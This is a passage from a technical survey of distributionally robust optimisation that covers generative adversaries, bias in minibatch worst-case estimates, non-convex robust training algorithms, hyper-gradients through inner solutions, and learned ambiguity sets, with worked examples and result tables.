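Wen and Yang trained a forecaster on 438 sequences of Californian electricity data and tested it on 14 data sets from other years and regions. These are the average squared errors:

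| Training method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0450 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.0342 |
| KL DRO | 0.0288 |
| Ordinary training with added diffusion data | 0.0271 |
| P-DRO | 0.0259 |
| Wasserstein ball in a generator's latent space | 0.0230 |
| GAS-DRO | 0.0163 |

GAS-DRO had the lowest error on every test set. However, adding data from a diffusion model, without any worst-case training, achieved 62 per cent of GAS-DRO's improvement over ordinary training, so the adversarial search accounts for at most the other 38 per cent.

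Zhang, Li and Jin (2026), in *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, criticise the cap on reconstruction loss because it limits an average over all training situations, which may be a poor guide to the situation in which a decision is due. Their method, GDRO, compares the outputs of the adversary and a nominal generator in the current situation, using a version of the Sinkhorn discrepancy that is zero for identical distributions. The comparison needs only samples, so the nominal generator can be a black box.

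GDRO was tested on stock ordering, with retail demand data from the M5 forecasting competition, and on 200 tasks in which a robot had to cross the paths of pedestrians. A collision meant coming within half a metre of a pedestrian's actual path.

| Method | Average cost of orders | Average order | Collisions | Robot reached its goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robustness | 1,230 | 64.6 | 22 | 200 |
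| KL reweighting | 1,459 | 71.3 | 14 | 200 |
| Free Wasserstein moves | 1,213 | 66.4 | 34 | 142 |
| GAS-DRO | 1,712 | 86.4 | not tested | not tested |
| GDRO | 1,203 | 67.1 | 11 | 195 |

GDRO had the lowest cost and the fewest collisions, but it beat the next-best method by less than 1 per cent on cost and by only three collisions. Its advantage in near misses was clearer, with 55 against 90 for KL reweighting. Free Wasserstein moves produced implausible pedestrian paths, and planning against them led to more collisions than planning without robustness. GAS-DRO ran out of stock least often, but it ordered so much that its costs were 39 per cent higher than without robustness.

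The convergence proofs for both generative methods assume an exact inner oracle, meaning that the generator is the best possible adversary at every update of the multiplier. Zhang, Li and Jin state this assumption and note that gradient ascent is not guaranteed to satisfy it. Wen and Yang's theorem doesn't list it, but their proof uses it. Both methods replace the hard search over inputs with a non-concave search over the weights of a neural network. If that search fails, the model is trained against an adversary that is too weak, and the estimated worst-case loss is too low.

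Even with an exact oracle, the guarantee for GDRO is loose. Its final error bound includes a term $2B$ that doesn't shrink with further iterations, where $B$ is the largest change in expected loss that any adversary can cause under the theory's assumptions. Minimising the nominal loss, with no regard to the adversary, already gives a decision whose worst-case loss is within $2B$ of the robust optimum, because no adversary can change any decision's loss by more than $B$. The bound therefore doesn't show that GDRO improves on nominal minimisation, and the case for using it depends on its experiments.

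## Estimating the worst-case objective from small batches

The exact gradient of a reweighting objective requires the loss on every training example. A simple shortcut is to draw a small random batch, solve the inner problem on it as if it were the whole training set, and take a gradient step with the resulting weights. Unlike batch gradients in ordinary training, the gradients this produces are generally biased.

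### Why small batches underestimate the worst case

In the running example with a KL penalty at $\tau=1$, a batch of one example allows only one weighting, so its objective value is that example's loss, and the average over the three possible batches is 2.333. Robust training with single-example batches is therefore the same as ordinary training, whichever divergence defines the ambiguity set. Batches of two, drawn without replacement, give the results below. The loss gradients are −1, 0 and 1, as before.

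| Losses in the batch | Penalised value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.620 | −0.269 |
| 1 and 4 | 3.355 | 0.905 |
| 2 and 4 | 3.434 | 0.881 |
| Average over batches | 2.803 | 0.506 |
| Full data | 3.071 | 0.802 |

Drawing with replacement makes the bias worse, since a batch may then contain the same example twice. The average value for batches of two falls to 2.647.

The error is always in this direction because of Jensen's inequality. The value for a batch is the logarithm of its mean of $e^{\ell}$. These means are 5.05, 28.66 and 30.99 for the three pairs, and their average, 21.57, equals the mean over the full data. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of the three logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the average.

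In *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) give an argument that also covers CVaR and the chi-squared sets. The dual formula expresses the worst case as an average over the data, minimised over one or two multipliers. If every batch used the multipliers that are optimal for the full data, the batch values would average to the full-data worst case, but minimising separately on each batch can only lower them.

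### Larger batches

The bias shrinks as the batch size $n$ grows. For losses between 0 and $B$, and batches drawn with replacement, Levy and colleagues prove these upper bounds on the bias, up to constant factors:

- CVaR: $B/\sqrt{\alpha n}$
- Chi-squared ball: $B\sqrt{(1+\rho)\log n/n}$
- Chi-squared penalty: $B^2/(\lambda n)$

They use half the chi-squared divergence defined earlier, which only changes the constants. The penalty has the best bound because its dual has a single multiplier and is smooth in that multiplier. The multiplier estimated from a batch is typically off by about $1/\sqrt n$, and near a minimum an error of that size changes the value by only about $1/n$.

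None of the bounds depends on the number of training examples. Apart from constants and logarithms, they can't be improved without further assumptions, because losses that take only two values come close to them. If the losses are spread out without large gaps, the bias falls at the faster rate of $1/n$ for all of these sets.

Zhang and colleagues extend the analysis to the rest of the Cressie-Read family with $1<k<2$, where the bound shrinks as $n^{-1/k_*}$ with $k_*=k/(k-1)$. At $k=1.5$, halving the bound takes a batch eight times as large, and this factor grows as $k$ approaches 1, the KL case. Their bound for the chi-squared ball has explicit constants, which show how conservative such bounds are. For a batch of 128, it is at least $0.39B$ even at a radius of zero, where the robust loss is the ordinary average and the batch estimate is unbiased.

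Relying on batch size alone requires a lot of computation in theory. For the chi-squared ball, keeping the bias below $\epsilon$ requires batches of order $\epsilon^{-2}$, and convex training takes order $\epsilon^{-2}$ steps, so the total is of order $\epsilon^{-4}$ gradient computations.

### Combining batches of random size

Multilevel Monte Carlo achieves the low bias of a very large batch while usually drawing a small one. Levy and colleagues adapt a version by Blanchet and Glynn. Starting from a minimum batch size $n_0$, each gradient estimate takes four steps:

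1. Draw a random level $J$, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. The highest level takes all the remaining probability.
2. Draw a batch of $2^Jn_0$ examples.
3. Compute the robust gradient on the whole batch and subtract the average of the robust gradients on its two halves.
4. Divide this difference by the probability of having drawn $J$, and add the robust gradient on the first $n_0$ examples.

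The difference in step 3 estimates how much the expected gradient changes when the batch size doubles. Dividing by the probability compensates for the rarity of the higher levels, so that each doubling counts once on average. The changes add up to the difference between the expected gradients of the smallest and largest batches, and the estimate has the same expected value as a gradient from the largest batch. With $n_0=10$ and ten levels, the largest batch has 10,240 examples, but the average batch has 110.

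The same method works for values. Suppose $n_0=1$, the draw is $J=1$ and the two examples have losses of 1 and 4. The pair has a KL value of 3.355 and the two single examples average 2.5, a difference of 0.855. Dividing this by 1/2 and adding the first example's loss gives 2.711. Individual estimates can be far off, especially when a high level multiplies the difference by a large number. But for CVaR and the chi-squared penalty, the average squared difference falls in inverse proportion to the batch size. This offsets the growing multiplier, so the squared size of the estimate grows only with the number of levels.

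This control fails for the chi-squared ball, so Levy and colleagues instead minimise the penalised objective plus $\lambda\rho$ jointly over the parameters and $\lambda$. Small values of $\lambda$ make the gradients noisy, and a direct search over the whole range of $\lambda$ would take computation on the order of $\epsilon^{-5}$. They therefore divide the range into intervals whose upper end is twice the lower end, solve the problem on each interval and keep the best solution.

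The resulting costs for convex losses do not depend on the number of training examples $N$ or the number of parameters. Here $\epsilon$ is the allowed gap between the robust loss and its minimum, and the orders ignore logarithms:

| Objective | Full-data method | Levy and colleagues | Proved lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | $N\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\alpha^{-1}\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\alpha^{-1}\epsilon^{-2}$ |
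| Chi-squared penalty | $N\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\lambda^{-1}\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\lambda^{-1}\epsilon^{-2}$ |
| Chi-squared ball | $N\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\rho\,\epsilon^{-3}$ | $\rho\,\epsilon^{-2}$ |

The first two results are therefore optimal in the worst case, while the paper left the best rate for the ball open.

### What happened in practice

Levy and colleagues tested the estimators by training linear classifiers on features from pretrained neural networks. One data set mixed 60,000 handwritten MNIST digits with 600 typed ones. The other was ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For the chi-squared penalty, they counted the passes over the data needed to get within 2 per cent of the best training objective:

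| Gradient estimate | ImageNet | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of 10 | 7 | not reached |
| Batches of 50 | 5 | 107 |
| Batches of 500 | 5 | 104 |
| Batches of 5,000 | 5 | 131 |
| Multilevel Monte Carlo, $n_0=10$ | not reached | not reached |
| Full data | 180 | 1,680 |

Multilevel Monte Carlo, which has the optimal guarantee, was the only method that never reached the target, because its extra variance slowed it down more than removing the bias helped. Plain batches of 50 or more did well on both data sets. Across the three robust objectives, batches of 50 to 5,000 needed 9 to 36 times less work than the full-data method.

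Small batches gave worst-case loss estimates that were biased downward by about as much as the theory predicts, but this bias harmed training much less than the worst-case bounds suggest. The parameters that minimise the batch objective were close to those that minimise the full objective.

On the digits, robust training lowered the loss on the worst subgroup by 17.5 to 27 per cent compared with ordinary training, and average performance barely worsened. The gains on ImageNet were smaller. Accuracy on the ten worst classes rose by about four percentage points, and average accuracy fell by about one.

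### Carrying the inner solution from batch to batch

Another remedy is to remember something about earlier batches. The KL gradient is a ratio:

$$\nabla V(\theta)=\frac{\frac1N\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\tau}\,\nabla\ell_i}{\frac1N\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\tau}}$$

The batch estimate of the numerator is unbiased, but dividing it by the batch's own mean of $e^{\ell/\tau}$ introduces bias, because that mean is high when the batch contains high losses. An algorithm can instead divide by a running average $u$ of the denominator. At each step it replaces $u$ with $(1-\beta)u+\beta\hat m$, where $\hat m$ is the new batch's mean and $\beta$ is a small number.

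In the running example, dividing by the correct denominator, 21.57, changes the gradients for the three pairs to −0.063, 1.203 and 1.266, which average exactly 0.802. If $u$ is out of date because the model has changed, the expected gradient still has the right direction but the wrong length. This problem belongs to stochastic compositional optimisation, which deals with functions of an expectation, and *An Online Method for A Class of Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) draws on it for non-convex robust training.

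Joint descent applies the same idea to other divergences. Duality turns the penalised problem into

$$\min_{\theta,\eta}\ \Big\{\eta+\frac\lambda N\sum_{i=1}^N\phi^*\Big(\frac{\ell_i-\eta}{\lambda}\Big)\Big\},\qquad \phi^*(t)=\max_{s}\{st-\phi(s)\}$$

The function $\phi^*$ is the conjugate of $\phi$, and its slope gives an example's weight relative to the nominal one. For any fixed $\eta$, the objective is an average over the training data, so a batch gradient is unbiased. The algorithm treats $\eta$ as one more parameter and updates it together with the model.

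For the KL penalty, the best $\eta$ is $\tau$ times the logarithm of the running average's target, which is 3.071 in the example, so the two methods track the same quantity. For the chi-squared penalty at $\lambda=1/2$, the best $\eta$ is the multiplier 2.5 found earlier. An outdated $\eta$ does more harm with this penalty than with KL because it changes the relative weights. At $\eta=2$, the third example counts three times as much as the second, when it should count five times as much.

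For convex losses, joint descent has a weaker guarantee than multilevel Monte Carlo. Its bound for CVaR is of order $\alpha^{-2}\epsilon^{-2}$, which is 50 times the multilevel bound at $\alpha=0.02$, ignoring constants. Work on neural networks has nevertheless started from joint descent because it is simple.

### Neural networks and other non-convex losses

When the loss is non-convex, the usual goal is to find a stationary point, so from here on $\epsilon$ is the tolerance on the gradient norm. For smooth problems with bounded noise, ordinary stochastic gradient descent reaches this tolerance in $O(\epsilon^{-4})$ gradient computations.

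The dual objective above violates both conditions even when the loss satisfies them. *Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the loss grows like $x^2$ but the dual objective grows like $x^4/4$, because the chi-squared conjugate squares the loss. The dual objective's curvature and the variance of its gradient are both unbounded, so a step size that works near the minimum can be far too large elsewhere.

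They prove that the curvature can grow only in step with the gradient. If $w$ contains both $\theta$ and a rescaled $\eta$, and $F$ is the dual objective, then

$$\|\nabla F(w)-\nabla F(w')\|\le\big(K_0+K_1\|\nabla F(w)\|\big)\,\|w-w'\|$$

for some constants $K_0$ and $K_1$. The noise obeys a similar limit. This suggests taking relatively small steps where the gradient is large. Their algorithm averages recent batch gradients (momentum), which reduces the noise, and then rescales the result so that every step has the same length. It reaches a stationary point of the robust loss at the standard $\epsilon^{-4}$ rate, without assuming that the loss is bounded.

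The proof requires a conjugate whose slope changes at a limited rate. The chi-squared penalty qualifies but the plain KL penalty doesn't, because its conjugate is exponential. CVaR fails too, because of the kink at its cut-off. Jin and colleagues replace that kink with a smooth curve, so that an example's relative weight rises gradually from 0 to the cap of $1/\alpha$:

$$\frac{e^t}{1-\alpha+\alpha e^t},\qquad t=\frac{\ell_i-\eta}{\lambda}$$

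As $\lambda$ falls to zero this becomes ordinary CVaR. With the smooth version, plain stochastic gradient descent also achieves the $\epsilon^{-4}$ rate.

The experiments covered predicting ages from more than 160,000 photographs of faces and classifying images from a version of CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes. In the age task with a chi-squared penalty, plain gradient descent had not converged after 100 passes over the data, while the normalised method converged after 25. Training on smoothed CVaR gave a lower final CVaR than training on CVaR itself, with far fewer spikes during training.

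On CIFAR-10, normalising the steps raised test accuracy in the worst class from 44.8 to 49.8 per cent, and average accuracy from 70.6 to 73.5 per cent. Both versions minimised the same robust objective, so these gains come from better optimisation and don't measure the benefit of robustness itself.

### A simpler account of the smoothness problem

*Revisiting Large-Scale Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that the difficulty with updating $\theta$ and $\eta$ together disappears if the algorithm updates them in turn. With $\eta$ fixed, the gradient in $\theta$ is a weighted sum of loss gradients. When $\theta$ moves, the sum changes at a bounded rate due to the changing weights, and in proportion to the total weight due to the changing loss gradients. The total weight equals one minus the slope of the objective in $\eta$, so the curvature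 in $\theta$ can be large only when that slope is large. The objective is always smooth in $\eta$, so ordinary gradient steps are enough to control the slope.

Their basic algorithm updates $\eta$ with a constant step size, then updates $\theta$ with a limited step length. Like the method of Jin and colleagues, it needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ gradient computations and allows unbounded losses, but the proof is much shorter. *An Online Method for A Class of Distributionally Robust Optimization* does not allow unbounded losses.

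A second version reduces the order to $\epsilon^{-3}$, so halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by 8 instead of 16. It estimates the gradient from a large batch only occasionally. In between, it computes the gradient on small batches at both the old and the new parameters and adds the difference to its previous estimate. Small steps produce small differences, which can be estimated with little noise. The method can beat the $\epsilon^{-4}$ limit for general stochastic problems because it assumes that each example's loss is smooth, not only the average loss.

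Zhang and colleagues first tested both algorithms on a regression problem, predicting life expectancy from 2,000 training records. Both outperformed plain gradient descent and the normalised method of Jin and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, with a linear classifier on pretrained features, the basic algorithm only matched the normalised method, while the second version converged faster.

In both tests the second version performed about as well as Normalized-SPIDER, which applies the same kind of noise reduction to all the variables together. *Generalized-Smooth Nonconvex Optimization is As Efficient As Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2023) introduced that method and treats DRO as one of several machine learning problems whose curvature grows with the gradient. So far, separating $\theta$ from $\eta$ has simplified the theory more than it has sped up training.

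### Fixing the radius instead of the penalty

The constrained form is harder because the algorithm must also find $\lambda$. The dual for the chi-squared ball contains $\max\{0,\ell_i-\eta\}^2$ divided by a multiple of $\lambda$, so its gradients can grow without bound as $\lambda$ approaches zero. Levy and colleagues cite a report by Namkoong and Duchi that direct joint descent failed to converge on this problem in practice.

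Zhang and colleagues' 2024 method keeps $\lambda$ above a small floor $\lambda_0$, which changes the robust loss by at most $2\lambda_0\rho$. It updates the model parameters with ordinary gradient steps and the pair $(\lambda,\eta)$ with the Frank-Wolfe method, which finds the corner of the allowed rectangle that minimises a linear approximation of the objective and moves part of the way towards it. Each step stays within the rectangle, so no correction is needed.

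The guarantee covers bounded losses and is of order $\epsilon^{-3k_*-5}$, which is $\epsilon^{-11}$ for the chi-squared ball. Halving the tolerance therefore multiplies the bound by 2,048. Most of this increase comes from the floor, which must shrink with $\epsilon$, making the objective less smooth. The exponent grows without limit as $k$ approaches 1, so the result does not cover the KL ball. The experiments suggest that the upper bound is very pessimistic. The theory requires batches of order $\epsilon^{-6}$ when updating $\lambda$ and $\eta$, or a million examples at $\epsilon=0.1$ ignoring constants, but the experiments used 128.

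In those experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained a convolutional network, AlexNet, on CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes. They compared the chi-squared ball with a penalised version that keeps $\lambda$ fixed:

| Training method | Accuracy in the weakest class | Average accuracy | Classes worse than with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.1% | 72.9% | – |
| Chi-squared ball | 49.4% | 73.5% | 5 of 10 |
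| Chi-squared penalty | 49.5% | 72.7% | 6 of 10 |

The constrained problem is much harder than the penalised one and did no better for the weakest class. Its main attraction is that the radius has a direct meaning, whereas a suitable $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the losses.

### Nested gradients for Sinkhorn objectives

A reweighting penalty has a single multiplier $\eta$ for the whole training set, but a Sinkhorn objective has one for every training example. Yang and colleagues derive its dual for a generalised Sinkhorn discrepancy, in which any suitable divergence $D_f$ can replace the usual entropy term. With $\sigma^2$ for the strength of that term, $c$ for the transport cost and $f^*$ for the conjugate of $f$, the value for example $i$ is

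$$\Psi_i(\theta)=\min_\eta\ \Big\{\eta+\lambda\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\nu}\Big[f^*\Big(\frac{\ell(\theta,Z)-\lambda c(z_i,Z)-\eta}{\lambda\sigma^2}\Big)\Big]\Big\}$$

where $\nu$ is a reference distribution, such as a normal distribution, that supplies the candidate points. The robust objective is the average of $\Psi_i$ over the training examples.

Each example needs its own $\eta$, because in the KL case the best $\eta$ is that example's smoothed worst-case value. Suppose three examples have losses 1, 2 and 4, each loss rises by 1 per unit of a single feature, and $\lambda=2$. The formula in the previous section then gives 1.25, 2.25 and 4.25 as the best values of $\eta$.

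The nested algorithm therefore has two loops. It draws a few training examples and, for each one, runs stochastic gradient descent on $\eta$ with points sampled from $\nu$. It then holds $\eta$ fixed, averages the weighted loss gradients over sampled points, and updates the model. The envelope theorem justifies holding $\eta$ fixed, so the method needs no second derivatives.

The earlier bilevel method needed both multilevel Monte Carlo and second derivatives. Another approach, for the KL version, used the logarithmic formula, with multilevel Monte Carlo to control the bias from the logarithm and a bisection search to find $\lambda$. Both techniques take many passes through the model at each step. When $\eta$ replaces the logarithm, a simple sample average is unbiased for any fixed $\eta$.

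Yang and colleagues prove that the numbers of iterations and samples their method needs grow only polynomially as the tolerance shrinks, and that neither depends on the size of the training set or the number of parameters. The result covers non-convex and unbounded losses, while the earlier analysis of the constrained Sinkhorn problem assumed convex, bounded losses. In experiments with logistic regression and neural networks on large data sets, the method made the models more robust to perturbed test data.

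## Differentiating through the inner solution

Holding the worst case fixed gives the right gradient only if both levels optimise the same quantity. When the outer problem scores something else, the implicit term survives, and an algorithm has to work out how the inner solution moves as the outer variables change. In robust training this happens in situations such as these:

- An analyst tunes the radius or the penalty multiplier. The inner problem fits the model to the training data, and the outer problem scores it on validation data.
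- A network learns the shape of the ambiguity set. The inner problem finds the robust decision for a given set, and the outer problem scores that decision on what actually happened.
- A classifier trains on altered inputs that an attack chooses by its own criterion, which differs from the training loss.

### The hyper-gradient formula

Let $x$ be the outer variable and $y^*(x)$ the only solution of an inner problem without constraints. The inner gradient is zero at the solution for every $x$:

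$$\nabla_y f^L(x,y^*(x))=0$$

Differentiating this equation with respect to $x$ gives $HJ+B=0$. Here $J$ is the derivative of $y^*$, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f^L$ in $y$ (the Hessian), and $B$ is the derivative of $\nabla_yf^L$ with respect to $x$. If $H$ is invertible, the implicit function theorem guarantees that $y^*$ is differentiable with $J=-H^{-1}B$, and the hyper-gradient is

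$$\nabla_xf^U-B^\top H^{-1}\nabla_yf^U$$

The order of the multiplications affects how many linear systems must be solved. Computing $J$ first requires one solve for each outer variable, whereas solving $Hv=\nabla_yf^U$ and then computing $B^\top v$ requires only one in total.

Example weights have to sum to one, so any change in them must sum to zero. This adds one row and one column to the system:

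$$\begin{pmatrix}H&\mathbf 1\\ \mathbf 1^\top&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}v\\ \nu\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\nabla_pf^U\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The extra unknown $\nu$ is a multiplier. If a weight is zero and would stay zero after a small change in $x$, its entry of $v$ is zero and we remove its row and column.

### Example weights: a solve of order n

Divergence penalties contain each weight in a separate term, so $H$ is diagonal. For the KL penalty its entries are $\tau/p_i$, and the system has the solution

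$$v_i=\frac{p_i(c_i-\bar c)}{\tau}$$

where $c_i$ is the derivative of the outer objective with respect to $p_i$, and $\bar c$ is the average of these derivatives under the weights $p$. Computing it takes two passes over $n$ stored numbers.

As a check, let the outer variable be $\tau$ and the outer objective the worst-case expected loss, without the penalty. Then $c_i=\ell_i$. For losses of 1, 2 and 4 at $\tau=1$, $v$ is (−0.111, −0.188, 0.299). The entries of $B$ are $\log(np_i)+1$, and the hyper-gradient is

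$$-B^\top v=-\frac{\mathrm{Var}_p(\ell)}{\tau^2}=-0.709$$

Raising $\tau$ from 1 to 1.01 lowers the worst-case expected loss from 3.6456 to 3.6385. The penalised value falls more slowly, at a rate of 0.574, which by the envelope theorem is the KL divergence.

If the outer variable is the model's parameters instead, $-B^\top v$ is $\sum_iv_i\nabla\ell_i$, the covariance term that appears when training drops the penalty.

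Leaving examples with zero weight in the linear system can give the wrong derivative. With the chi-squared penalty at $\lambda=1/2$, the weights are 0, 0.167 and 0.833, and the derivative of the worst-case expected loss with respect to $\lambda$ is −1.333. Keeping the first example in the system gives −2.667, twice the correct value, because the system then allows its zero weight to become negative.

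### Model parameters: a much larger system

Tuning $\tau$ on validation data makes the model parameters $\theta$ the inner variable. The inner objective is the robust loss, already maximised over the weights. Its Hessian and the derivative of its solution are

$$H=\sum_ip_i\nabla^2\ell_i+\frac1\tau\mathrm{Cov}_p(\nabla\ell,\nabla\ell),\qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\tau}=\frac{1}{\tau^2}H^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}_p(\ell,\nabla\ell)$$

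This Hessian has a row and a column for every model parameter, and it is usually far from diagonal.

The two groups in the earlier example have losses $w^2$ and $(w-2)^2+1$, where $w$ is a single parameter. With a KL penalty at $\tau=1$, the robust solution is $w=1.166$ and the group weights are 0.417 and 0.583. The Hessian is 5.89 and the covariance is −0.326, so $w$ falls by 0.055 per unit of $\tau$, towards the equal-weight solution at $w=1$. If the two groups are equally common in the validation data, the hyper-gradient is −0.018 and $\tau$ should rise. If three quarters of the validation data come from the second group, the hyper-gradient is +0.037 and $\tau$ should fall.

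For a single number such as $\tau$, training at five or ten values and comparing validation losses is simpler than computing hyper-gradients, and the training runs are easy to do in parallel. Hyper-gradients become useful when there are many outer variables. A transport cost for ten features can have 55 adjustable coefficients, and a grid with only three values for each would have $3^{55}$ points.

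### Ways to compute the implicit term

For large problems, most methods never form $H$. Automatic differentiation can multiply $H$ by a vector using a small multiple of the compute needed for one gradient. Below, $m$ is the number of inner variables, $K$ is the number of inner steps, and $\kappa$ is the condition number of $H$ (the ratio of its largest to smallest eigenvalue).

| Method | Time | Memory |
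|---|---|---|
| Direct solution | order $m^3$ | order $m^2$ |
| Conjugate gradients | order $\sqrt\kappa$ Hessian-vector products | a few vectors of length $m$ |
| Neumann series | order $\kappa$ Hessian-vector products | a few vectors of length $m$ |
| Unrolling | a backward pass through all $K$ inner steps | $K$ copies of the inner variables |
| Truncated unrolling | a backward pass through the last $k$ steps | $k$ copies of the inner variables |

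The Neumann series approximates the inverse by a sum,

$$H^{-1}\approx\alpha\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}(I-\alpha H)^j$$

with a step size $\alpha$ below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $H$. In the two-group example with $\alpha=0.1$, one term gives 59 per cent of the correct derivative, three terms give 93 per cent and five give 99 per cent. Larger problems are usually much worse conditioned. At $\kappa=100$, the standard bounds guarantee an error below 1 per cent after about 460 Neumann terms or 27 conjugate-gradient steps. Both guarantees require $H$ to be positive definite, which often fails for neural networks.

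Unrolling differentiates through every step of the inner algorithm. It needs no linear solve or optimality condition, but the backward pass uses the intermediate results from all $K$ inner steps. To save memory, an implementation can store about $\sqrt K$ of these results and recompute the rest, which takes roughly one extra run of the inner steps. With only one or two outer variables, it can instead carry the derivative forward alongside the inner solution, so that memory doesn't grow with $K$.

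Truncated unrolling differentiates through only the last $k$ steps. If gradient descent has converged before those steps begin, the result equals the Neumann series with $k$ terms, so both have the same bias.

The choice between these methods often depends on memory. For a network with 10 million parameters stored in four bytes each, a dense Hessian would take 400 terabytes. Unrolling 100 steps would take 4 gigabytes for the parameters alone, while conjugate gradients needs a few vectors of 40 megabytes each.

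### Learning an ambiguity set from its decisions

Ma, Ning and Du (2024), in *Differentiable Distributionally Robust Optimization Layers*, train a neural network to output the parameters of an ambiguity set that limits a few average deviations. The network's input is whatever is known before the decision, such as market conditions. An optimisation layer then finds the decision with the lowest worst-case cost, and the network is trained on the loss from that decision once the real outcome is known.

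The two levels have different objectives here, because the layer optimises for a worst case while training is based on the actual result. For continuous decisions, Ma, Ning and Du reduce the robust problem to a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem that standard solvers can handle, and apply the implicit function theorem to its optimality conditions.

Yes-or-no decisions have no useful derivative, since they stay the same until they suddenly flip. The layer therefore replaces the best discrete decision with a probability distribution over all of them. A decision $d$ whose worst-case cost is $f_d$, after optimising the continuous part, gets a probability proportional to $e^{-f_d/s}$, where $s$ controls the smoothing. Training minimises the average of the realised losses $l_d$ under these probabilities. The gradient with respect to a set parameter $a$ is

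$$-\frac1s\mathrm{Cov}\Big(\frac{\partial f_d}{\partial a},\,l_d\Big)+\mathbb E\Big[\frac{\partial l_d}{\partial x_d}\,\frac{\partial x_d}{\partial a}\Big]$$

where $x_d$ is the best continuous decision given $d$. The covariance moves probability towards discrete decisions with low realised losses, and the other term adjusts the continuous decisions. As $s$ falls to zero, the smoothed objective approaches the original one.

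Listing all the decisions soon becomes impossible, so the algorithm finds a few of the best by repeated solves and samples the rest with importance weights. The paper calls the resulting estimates unbiased, but it uses self-normalised importance sampling, which is generally biased in finite samples.

The network may also output parameters that define an empty ambiguity set. A projection step prevents this by adjusting the parameters until the set contains a distribution estimated from similar past cases.

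Ma, Ning and Du tested their method on a four-product problem in which a shop could buy any quantity at the retail price or a fixed lot at a lower wholesale price. They compared it with ambiguity sets built from the true moments of demand, which a real forecaster would not know. Their method, which learns from decisions, still did better by 18 to 21 per cent on average across three kinds of set. Accurate moments evidently aren't enough to make a set good for decisions, because the set can still contain implausible distributions that make the decision too cautious.

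They also tested portfolios of 40 assets with continuous decisions. Learning from decisions gave an average percentage profit of 0.289, compared with 0.268 for an earlier method by Costa and Iyengar and 0.082 for a network trained only to predict the set's parameters. When a fifth of the assets came only in fixed amounts, the advantage over prediction was larger for bigger portfolios:

| Number of assets | Trained on decisions | Trained on predictions |
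|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1561 | 0.0583 |
| 40 | 0.1763 | 0.0634 |
| 60 | 0.2145 | 0.0479 |

Both columns report results for robust decisions, so these gains come from the training target and don't measure the benefit of robustness. The outer objective is an average loss and doesn't require the learned set to contain the true distribution, so training could remove the protection the set is meant to provide.

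### A coverage requirement, and a solve that can be avoided

Ohnemus, Fochesato and colleagues (2025), in *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets*, add a requirement of this kind. They learn the transport cost of a Wasserstein-type set, so that moving data in some directions costs more than in others. The cost of moving a point from $z'$ to $z$ is $\|L^\top(z-z')\|$ or its square, where $L$ is a lower triangular matrix. For a portfolio $w$ with average returns $\bar r$, the unsquared cost gives a worst-case loss of

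$$-w^\top\bar r+\rho\,\|L^{-1}w\|$$

Making $L$ larger always lowers this loss, because it shrinks the ambiguity set. Without a limit, the method would reduce to ordinary training. Ohnemus and colleagues therefore require the set to contain the true distribution with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. They estimate this probability by resampling the data and checking how often the resampled distribution lies within the radius of the original one. During training, they add a smooth penalty if this happens too rarely.

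Their algorithm solves a cone program for the current $L$, differentiates its solution through the KKT conditions, and updates $L$. The differentiation requires solving a linear system, which they count as having $n+2m$ equations for $n$ primal variables and $m$ constraint rows. Solving it by elimination takes time proportional to the cube of the number of equations. With squared transport costs, 1,000 data points and ten assets, their formulation gives about 25,000 equations, and doubling the data multiplies the time by about eight. Exploiting the many zeros in the matrix could reduce the time.

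For the objective they actually minimise, the solve isn't necessary. The outer problem scores the same worst-case loss that the inner problem minimises, so the envelope theorem applies, in the version that allows constraints to depend on the outer variable. In their cone program, $Ax+s=b$ with $s$ in a cone, only $A$ depends on $L$, and the derivative of the worst-case loss is

$$y^{*\top}\,\frac{\partial A}{\partial L_{jk}}\,x^*$$

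The solver returns both the solution $x^*$ and the multipliers $y^*$. In the portfolio formula above, this means differentiating $\rho\|L^{-1}w\|$ with $w$ held fixed. The coverage penalty doesn't depend on the decision, so it adds no implicit term either. The differentiable layer is still useful for outer objectives such as validation loss, where the derivative of the decision matters.

Ohnemus and colleagues tested portfolios of three assets on 50 different return distributions, with ten data sets from each, and scored them by their average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases. On average, learning $L$ improved both the worst-case score and the score under the true distribution, with larger gains when data were scarce. Linear regression on ten true models gave similar results. The learned sets usually still contained the true distribution, whereas training without the coverage penalty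 could shrink them until they excluded it. However, the resampling check has no theoretical guarantee.

### Reweighted adversarial examples

Adversarial training can leave some classes poorly protected. Sow, Lin and colleagues (2023) report in *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* that a standard method can average 49 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 but reach only 14 per cent on the weakest class. Their method alters every image, then gives more weight to the images with the highest losses, using a KL penalty of strength $r$. The alteration $\delta_i$ to image $i$ minimises the attack's own objective $\ell'_i$.

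The KL weights have the usual closed form and share the outer objective, so an algorithm can hold them fixed. The alterations need not share it. Writing $p_i$ for the weights, the gradient is

$$\sum_ip_i\Big(\nabla_\theta\ell_i+J_i^\top\nabla_\delta\ell_i\Big)$$

where $J_i$ is the derivative of $\delta_i$ with respect to the model parameters. If the attack simply maximises the training loss, the terms with $J_i$ vanish as well.

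The Hessian has a separate block for each image, so one batched computation can handle many images. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a dense block would have 9.4 million entries. Iterative methods avoid storing the block, but every step requires another Hessian-vector product through the network.

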